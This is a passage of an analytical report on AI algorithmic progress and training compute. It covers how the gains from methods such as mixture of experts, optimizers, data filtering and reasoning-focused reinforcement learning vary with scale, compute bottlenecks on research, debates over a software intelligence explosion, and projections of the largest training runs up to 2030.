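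Ramani and Jain's simplified model would have suggested the opposite. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, AdamW's gain over SGD was nearly constant across scales.

That comparison may understate AdamW's practical value. The same researchers found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers trained with SGD using batches of more than 128 texts. Large runs need large batches, and Tian and colleagues found that the best batch size grows with about the 0.36 power of compute. An optimizer that only works with small batches would be of little use at 10²⁵ FLOP, however efficient it was at 10¹⁷ FLOP.

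### Data filtering

Patel and Han suspected that the 12.0× gain from better data in their small models would shrink in larger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) had already reported evidence for this from models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

Training on all of Common Crawl was too expensive, so the researchers took random samples and applied standard filters to them. The smallest sample had 670 million tokens. The loosest of the five filters kept about half of it, the filter for the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13 percent, and the strictest kept 2.1 percent. The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text for as long as it helped, and measured the loss on three separate collections of cleaner text.

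The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best results with the most compute. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely to do better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions.

Mohri and colleagues also attribute this to capacity, and suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from the rest. They support this with an experiment that added documents with the words in random order to the sample. These documents harmed small models, but a model with 330 million parameters, after enough training, performed better with them than without them, even when there were several times as many scrambled documents as real ones. Scrambled text still shows which words occur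 together. Fluent but false text would probably do more damage, but in a brief check on several academic subjects they found at least ten times as many web pages supporting a correct answer as contradicting it.

When there is more text, it takes more compute before training without a filter becomes the better choice. For a model with a billion parameters, this happened after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through one of 10 billion, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁸, 4 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A sample 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times more compute to reach that point.

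Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. Two extrapolation methods gave similar answers and fit the data closely. But the largest sample had only 10 billion tokens, so the projection extrapolates across a 24,000-fold increase in text and roughly nine orders of magnitude in compute. The experiments also used only dense models, with no synthetic data and far fewer duplicate documents than the full crawl contains.

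Taken at face value, the 10³⁰ FLOP figure means filtering should remain useful for some time, since it is about 2,000 times the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite. The more immediate problem is that strict filters leave too little text. A widely used one leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of the full crawl. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters, which takes only about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, needs about 20 trillion tokens, and more than about four passes over the same text brings diminishing returns.

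The value of any fixed filter shrinks as compute budgets grow. Past the crossing point, training on the filtered text can't match the best result from the unfiltered text at any budget, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Developers can keep some of the gain by loosening the filter as their budgets grow. Even so, a forecaster who multiplies a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by the 12.0× measured at 10¹⁹ is very likely overestimating its effective compute.

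### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

After pre-training, developers now train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Models trained this way learn to reason at length before they answer. Forethought considers this probably the largest single improvement in AI performance in the last few years.

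In the best-known estimate, Ho and Berg (2025) put the gain from switching from conventional to reasoning models as equivalent to 10× more pre-training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite this figure but leave it out of their own accounting. Because the estimate covers only one generation of models, it doesn't show whether the gain would have been, say, 3× in a smaller model or 30× in a larger one.

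Small models can be expected to benefit less, because the method can only reinforce successful attempts. A model that gets 16 attempts at a problem, with a 10 percent chance of solving it each time, will succeed at least once in about 81 percent of cases. If the chance is 0.1 percent, that falls to 1.6 percent, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Forethought reports that several studies found small models levelling off far below larger ones under this kind of training.

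That is suggestive, but it isn't quite evidence of scale dependence. A small model is worse at most tasks before reinforcement learning starts, so we would expect it to finish lower even if the training were equivalent to exactly 10× the pre-training compute at every size. To test for scale dependence, we would need to compare how much more pre-training compute each model would have needed to do as well without reinforcement learning. For some tasks, no amount may be enough. If reinforcement learning raises the best performance a model can reach, instead of helping it reach the same performance faster, the gain is undefined. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accordingly lists reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency.

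A proper scaling study would also have to vary the budgets for pre-training and reinforcement learning separately. Developers publish too little about their reinforcement learning budgets for Epoch AI to estimate even a trend. Forethought says much of the value probably lies in how well the training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and it knows of no agreed way to measure that. The Forethought author would be surprised if the gain didn't grow with scale at all, but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence.

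No published function relates the gain from reinforcement learning to training compute. A forecast can include the 10× as a one-off multiplier or assume it grows, but the growth rate would be a guess.

| Innovation | Compute tested (FLOP) | Gain at the low end | Gain at the high end | As compute rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts over dense (Tian and colleagues) | 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.9× | 5.1× | Grows |
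| Mixture of experts over dense (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to about 7 × 10¹⁹ | 16× at 3 × 10¹⁸ | 19× at 2 × 10²⁰, extrapolated | Grows slowly |
| AdamW over SGD (Gundlach and colleagues) | About 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 1.67× | About the same | Stays level |
| Matrix-based optimizers over AdamW (Ma) | About 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | 1.4× | 1.1× | Shrinks |
| RefinedWeb filter over no filter (Mohri and colleagues) | Crossing points from 4 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ | Above 1× before the crossing | None after it | Shrinks |
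| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (Ho and Berg) | No scaling study | – | About 10×, at one point in time | Unknown |

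## How much compute it takes to discover innovations

A method can depend on compute in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may help mainly in large training runs, or researchers may need large experiments to discover it. The transformer helps mostly in large runs, but discovering it took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates a total of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in the 2017 paper that introduced it. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, could supply that in a little over a day.

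The difference matters when a developer's largest training runs stop growing. Scale-dependent methods then stop gaining value, but the developer may still have enough compute to find new ones through experiments.

### What the innovations in two open models cost to develop

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that came from earlier models in each line. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He recorded the speed of the hardware separately, because some innovations need many chips at once but very little running time. ZeRO, for example, divides the memory that training needs among many chips. Testing it took negligible FLOP but about 50,000 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), the capacity of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 used negligible FLOP.

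Among the other 27 innovations, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95 percent interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and hardware capacity grew 2.1× a year. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

This growth doesn't prove that newer ideas need more compute. Researchers tend to use the chips they have, and in Barnett's data, teams with more hardware also used more FLOP.

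He then estimates that about half of the innovations could still have been discovered if regulators had capped experiments at the FLOP used to train GPT-2, and about half if they had limited researchers to 8 H100s. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But the two caps rule out different innovations. In his table, a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP allows 21 of the 36. Several of those are methods for dividing work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which nobody could have tested at full size on 8 H100s. Only about 14 pass both caps. The table also has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, and 12 of those used more than 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Several of the 12 used more than 10²³ FLOP, which 8 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about a year to supply.

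The estimates could be too low or too high. Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported, so he misses failed attempts and most of the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, by running smaller trials and stopping the unpromising ones earlier. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published.

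### What a count of innovations hides

Counting innovations gives each one the same weight, whether it is the transformer or a new format for 8-bit numbers. Barnett leaves for future work a comparison of how much compute each innovation took to discover with how much it helped, but a rough comparison is possible using estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and, for mixture of experts, from Tian and colleagues.

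| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Estimated gain | As training compute rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.67× over SGD | Stays level |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 352× over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Grows |
| Rotary embeddings | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44× | Probably stays level |
| Chinchilla allocation | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Grows |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2–7× for mixture of experts in general | Grows slowly |

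A cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP on all of these experiments would have allowed the transformer and its later components but ruled out the Chinchilla experiments and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts work. The allowed innovations account for about three-quarters, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360× gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, and almost all of that share comes from the transformer. They account for only about an eighth of the gain that came after the switch to transformers.

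These shares are crude. Mixture of experts is older than DeepSeek's version of it, and Hoffmann and colleagues might have found their rule with smaller runs. But the share of progress that survives is either three-quarters or an eighth, depending on whether the total includes one innovation, so the survival of half the catalogue is a very poor guide to it. A forecaster who expects another discovery that is as large as the transformer and takes little compute to find should worry much less about experiment compute than one who expects only refinements.

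### Replacing experiments with researchers

If experiment compute is scarce, a developer can hire more researchers to choose and design experiments better. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, usually written σ. Economists estimate it from how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and firms then use 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing. When σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

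*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the study by Whitfill and Wu that reached opposite answers with two models. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simpler model leads to the equation

ln(X/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where X is research compute, H the number of employees, w their average wage and r the price of a FLOP. Headcounts come from a commercial database. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so when the relative price of labour doubled, firms used about six times more compute per employee.

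The other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The input is then the number of such experiments, m·X/C, where C is training compute and m allows for extrapolation from smaller trials. This changes the equation to

ln(X/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln C + constant

and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

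The two models give different results because one uses the price of a FLOP and the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest AI models. FLOPs became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally, which looks like firms substituting compute for researchers. Experiments at the largest scale became more expensive because the largest AI models grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace the experiments.

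The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this holds the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, since X is C divided by three. Once the regression controls for C, most of what is left to explain is headcount, so a good fit is weak evidence about how developers trade researchers against experiments.

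The first result, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements, while the other two estimates imply substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

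### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues avoid estimating this elasticity by assuming that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

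Y = F(G·C)

Suppose that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by s percent. Then

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of G)

with all growth rates in logarithms. Under the experiment assumption, the growth of the gain G settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If developers also divide their research and development (R&D) compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

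growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. If λ/β was constant, s must have been constant too, which means the horizon is a power of effective compute. If that relationship continues, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to compute's growth rate, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

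Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same methods, to check whether s is constant. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against training compute was roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient balance of parameters and data. The estimated s is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

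This check supports the link between compute and capability. It doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, so the halving result still depends on that assumption.

The same slope gives their estimate of past algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, which at that slope requires roughly 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods, including post-training, account for the remaining 3.5×. This calculation doesn't depend on the experiment assumption. Under the calendar assumption, better methods would keep multiplying effective compute by 3.5 each year regardless of compute growth, so halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

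To illustrate a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept to its earlier trend. If they have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and stricter standards because more of the progress they require has to happen after the slowdown begins.

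The forecast dates are already less useful than the delay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the doubling time of the horizon at four to seven months, so a forecast that starts from a seven-month doubling time may be too slow. The delay could also be longer than in the main forecast. For a one-week horizon, it rose from two years to seven when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, which the flattening in their data might suggest.

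### Whether experiments have to be large

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues against a strict compute bottleneck. He accepts that researchers have to run experiments, but thinks they might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute.

Whitfill and Wu's second model already allows for some extrapolation from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over to the frontier, m is 1,000, and a developer can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But a constant m doesn't change the elasticity or remove the bottleneck. For Davidson's argument to work on fixed hardware, researchers have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

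The studies of optimizers and data filters suggest that this is possible but requires care. The gains from the newest optimizers and from strict filtering shrink with scale, so a developer who tested at only one small size would have overrated both. But both trends were visible in runs of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest training runs today use hundreds of thousands of times more compute than that.

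Davidson also argues that the bottleneck theory conflicts with the past decade's progress. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near their size. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did. Barnett's figures fit the claim that these experiments became rarer. The FLOP used to discover each published innovation grew 2.5× a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1×, so the experiments shrank by nearly 40 percent a year relative to those training runs.

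However, the world total may be the wrong thing to count, because a leading company needs only enough compute for its own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its R&D compute on final training runs in 2024. The other 90 percent would in principle have been enough for nine more sets of runs of the same size, so large experiments may not have been scarce at the companies where they mattered most.

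It is also hard to know whether discovery slowed. If the gains from algorithmic methods grow with training compute, existing methods become more valuable every year as training runs get larger. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore stay steady even if new discoveries became rarer. Davidson's argument is strong if measured progress comes mainly from new methods, but much weaker if much of it comes from using old methods at larger scale.

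Josephson calls the objection fair but replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than these companies had for experiments a few years ago or than most outsiders have now. He thinks such mid-scale experiments, guided by researchers' judgement and theory, are probably enough to identify methods that work well at scale. A hundred H100s running for a month at 40 percent of peak speed supply about 10²³ FLOP, close to what the most compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's catalogue required.

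This reply replaces the claim that experiments must be near the frontier with a weaker one, that companies with more compute have an advantage in finding improvements. The weaker claim seems right, but Josephson also says that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and his main example is the transformer. Although validating the transformer at scale took a lot of compute, the published development work did not, even if the true total was several times Barnett's figure.

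### Whether AI research could accelerate on fixed hardware

Much of this dispute is about what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that better AI systems could improve algorithms fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, so that progress would accelerate without more chips. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

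In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether progress accelerates depends on σ and the ratio λ/β, which measures how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. If compute and researchers are substitutes, progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1. If they are complements, it accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

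Estimates of the ratio are close to 1. Anson Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), use yearly growth of about 3.7× in research compute, 2.3× in researchers and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on researchers, λ/β is

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

where 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 are the logarithms of those growth rates. If compute is then held fixed, only the third that comes from researchers can still grow, and the return falls to about 0.3. That is far too low for acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gets a similar central value of 1.07 for what it calls efficiency returns, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49 percent of its simulations, but its model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so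 this is better evidence about diminishing returns than about compute bottlenecks.

Davidson calculates how the limit on the speed of AI progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. With an elasticity of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, unlimited AI researchers on today's hardware could speed up progress by at most about 6×. With an elasticity of 0.83, the limit is 32×. He finds limits below 10× implausible because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise all of the software, options with few equivalents in manufacturing. He thinks the true elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. These are judgements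 informed partly by conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured such a limit.

Cunningham and colleagues try to test the feedback loop with current data, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and that a 1 percent increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index. Under these assumptions, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

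Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

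The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the speedup, and making people faster speeds up research less when it also needs experiments. If labour had the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, a fourfold speedup of labour would multiply total research effort by only about 1.6, an increase of 3 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, because it relies on the 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. With Anson Ho's newer central estimate of 10×, the same calculation would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent that they estimate. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, one of the least certain numbers in the field.

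The calculation also treats a better algorithm and a larger training run as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of scale dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs grow, so AI researchers might discover methods that nobody has enough hardware to use.

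But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues think it could still allow rapid improvement on fixed hardware. They say Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that past progress favoured large scales, a stronger claim than the LSTM experiments justify. Epoch AI calls the evidence for the resulting bottleneck suggestive but "shaky", and thinks automated researchers might overcome any such bottleneck.

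So far, AI agents seem to run short of good ideas even when experiments are cheap. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. The agents found the first improvements at low cost, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns diminished much more slowly.

A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then measure how much each team improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing some researchers with AI agents. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

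## How much training compute could be available in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the physical compute used in a single training run could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the likely training compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, though it didn't predict that anybody would pay for one.

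### The 2024 feasibility study

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain only part of the total supply of power and chips.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
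| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the least familiar of these constraints. In every training step, data has to pass through the model's layers in order, which takes some minimum time. Developers can process more tokens per step, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens barely improve the model. Larger models therefore need more sequential steps, and eventually the steps no longer fit into the time available for training.

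Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times more power-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times longer. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need roughly 200 times the power of Llama's, or about 6 GW.

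On the supply side, it expected American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW to AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 percent of its share for one training run, that run could draw about 8 GW.

The 2024 study's power forecast now looks cautious. It projected that the leading company would have about 10 GW in 2030, but OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI meets its plan, it will reach the projected level about three years early.

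### Bigger data centres, but few bigger runs

Training runs have not kept pace, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. In a July 2026 copy of its key findings, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

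One reason was a shortage of chips. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a run of that size until 2027.

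In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that the largest pre-training runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably one of them. A comment on another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, shows how to calculate that number. About 300 megawatts of chips can perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and running them for three months at 40 percent of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a reasonable estimate of how much compute Anthropic could have used, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic used that much.

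Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. When developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to sort models by compute, but it would be circular in a study of algorithmic progress, because a model with better methods would be mistaken for one trained with more compute.

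Much more is public about data centres. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Its chips also improved, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent of peak, the whole site could therefore supply about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. Its owner rents part of the site to Anthropic and would have to give up that revenue to do a run of that size.

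Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest training run will use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the figure projected in 2024. It estimates that such a run would need about 10 GW and a cluster costing some $200 billion, and identifies investment as the main uncertainty. The report also describes this as 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models, but 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the compute of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). The absolute figure is safer to use because it doesn't depend on which model counts as today's largest.

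### How long a run can last

A developer with a fixed set of chips can get more compute by training for longer. But starting earlier also means using older chips and older methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a rate g, and that the developer wants a model ready by a certain date. The effective compute of a run of length T is then proportional to

T·e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses 3× a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35× for chip performance per dollar. Adding the logarithms gives a g of 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

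The length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

The nine-month limit depends on the assumption that methods improve with calendar time, so that a developer gains by waiting. With algorithmic progress of 10× a year, the same formula gives 4.6 months. With the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured in small models, it gives 16 months. If methods gained value only because runs got larger, waiting would bring only better chips, and the limit would be more than three years, though competition would force a release long before then.

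Actual runs may be much shorter than the limit. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. The 2024 power estimate is based on runs three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days. If runs stay at 72 days, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 GW instead of 6 GW.

### Reinforcement learning changes what there is to count

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Reasoning methods, with their estimated 10× gain, then made extra post-training a more compute-efficient way to improve a model than extra pre-training. This helps explain why OpenAI used a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The smaller run was enough to beat GPT-4.5, and OpenAI lacked the time and experiment compute to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

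Such savings can't continue for long. Tripling the compute for reinforcement learning adds only 2 percent to a run's total when it starts at 1 percent, but doubles the total once it equals the compute for pre-training. One estimate had reinforcement learning compute growing tenfold every four months, so Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing again within about a year and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

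Reinforcement learning also eases two of the constraints in the 2024 study. Much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which developers can spread over several sites more easily than pre-training. The method needs little human-written text as well. To train R1, DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens of data from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and no more than 20 percent in reinforcement learning. A data centre that switches from pre-training to reinforcement learning may therefore deliver half as many FLOP, or fewer. The boundary of a training run is also less clear than it was. If a large model writes the training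 data for a small one, the small model's training compute may or may not include the compute the large one used.

### Total compute and the largest run

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, while the best models used at most a few times more training compute than GPT-4. Much of the difference went to running models for users. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought about 49 percent more computing power than the year before, as it has on average since 2023, R&D compute grew roughly 2.7-fold in 2025. That is well below the fourfold growth in total compute, but much faster than the growth of the largest training run.

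Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. A developer can still increase its experiment compute for years while its largest run stays the same size, and under the experiment assumption its methods would keep improving.

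Later in the decade the reverse could happen. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, and within five years they use about 80 percent of the total. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. A developer could still enlarge its biggest training run by moving chips from experiments or from serving users.

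### Three paths to mid-2030

The paths below start from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. The last two columns show how many H100 equivalents a single run would use at 8-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed. The 40 percent figure is optimistic if much of the run is reinforcement learning.

| Path | Growth per year | Largest run in mid-2030 | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips for an 8.6-month run |
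|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to the 2024 feasibility estimate | 3.3× | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (400×) | 29 million | 11 million |
| Slow growth | 2× | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP (32×) | 2.3 million | 0.9 million |
| No growth | 1× | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (1×) | 72,000 | 28,000 |

Grok 4, the starting point, was the largest known training run, but Transformer reports that it was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Multiplying xAI's compute by the gain from the best methods may therefore combine its hardware with another company's algorithms.

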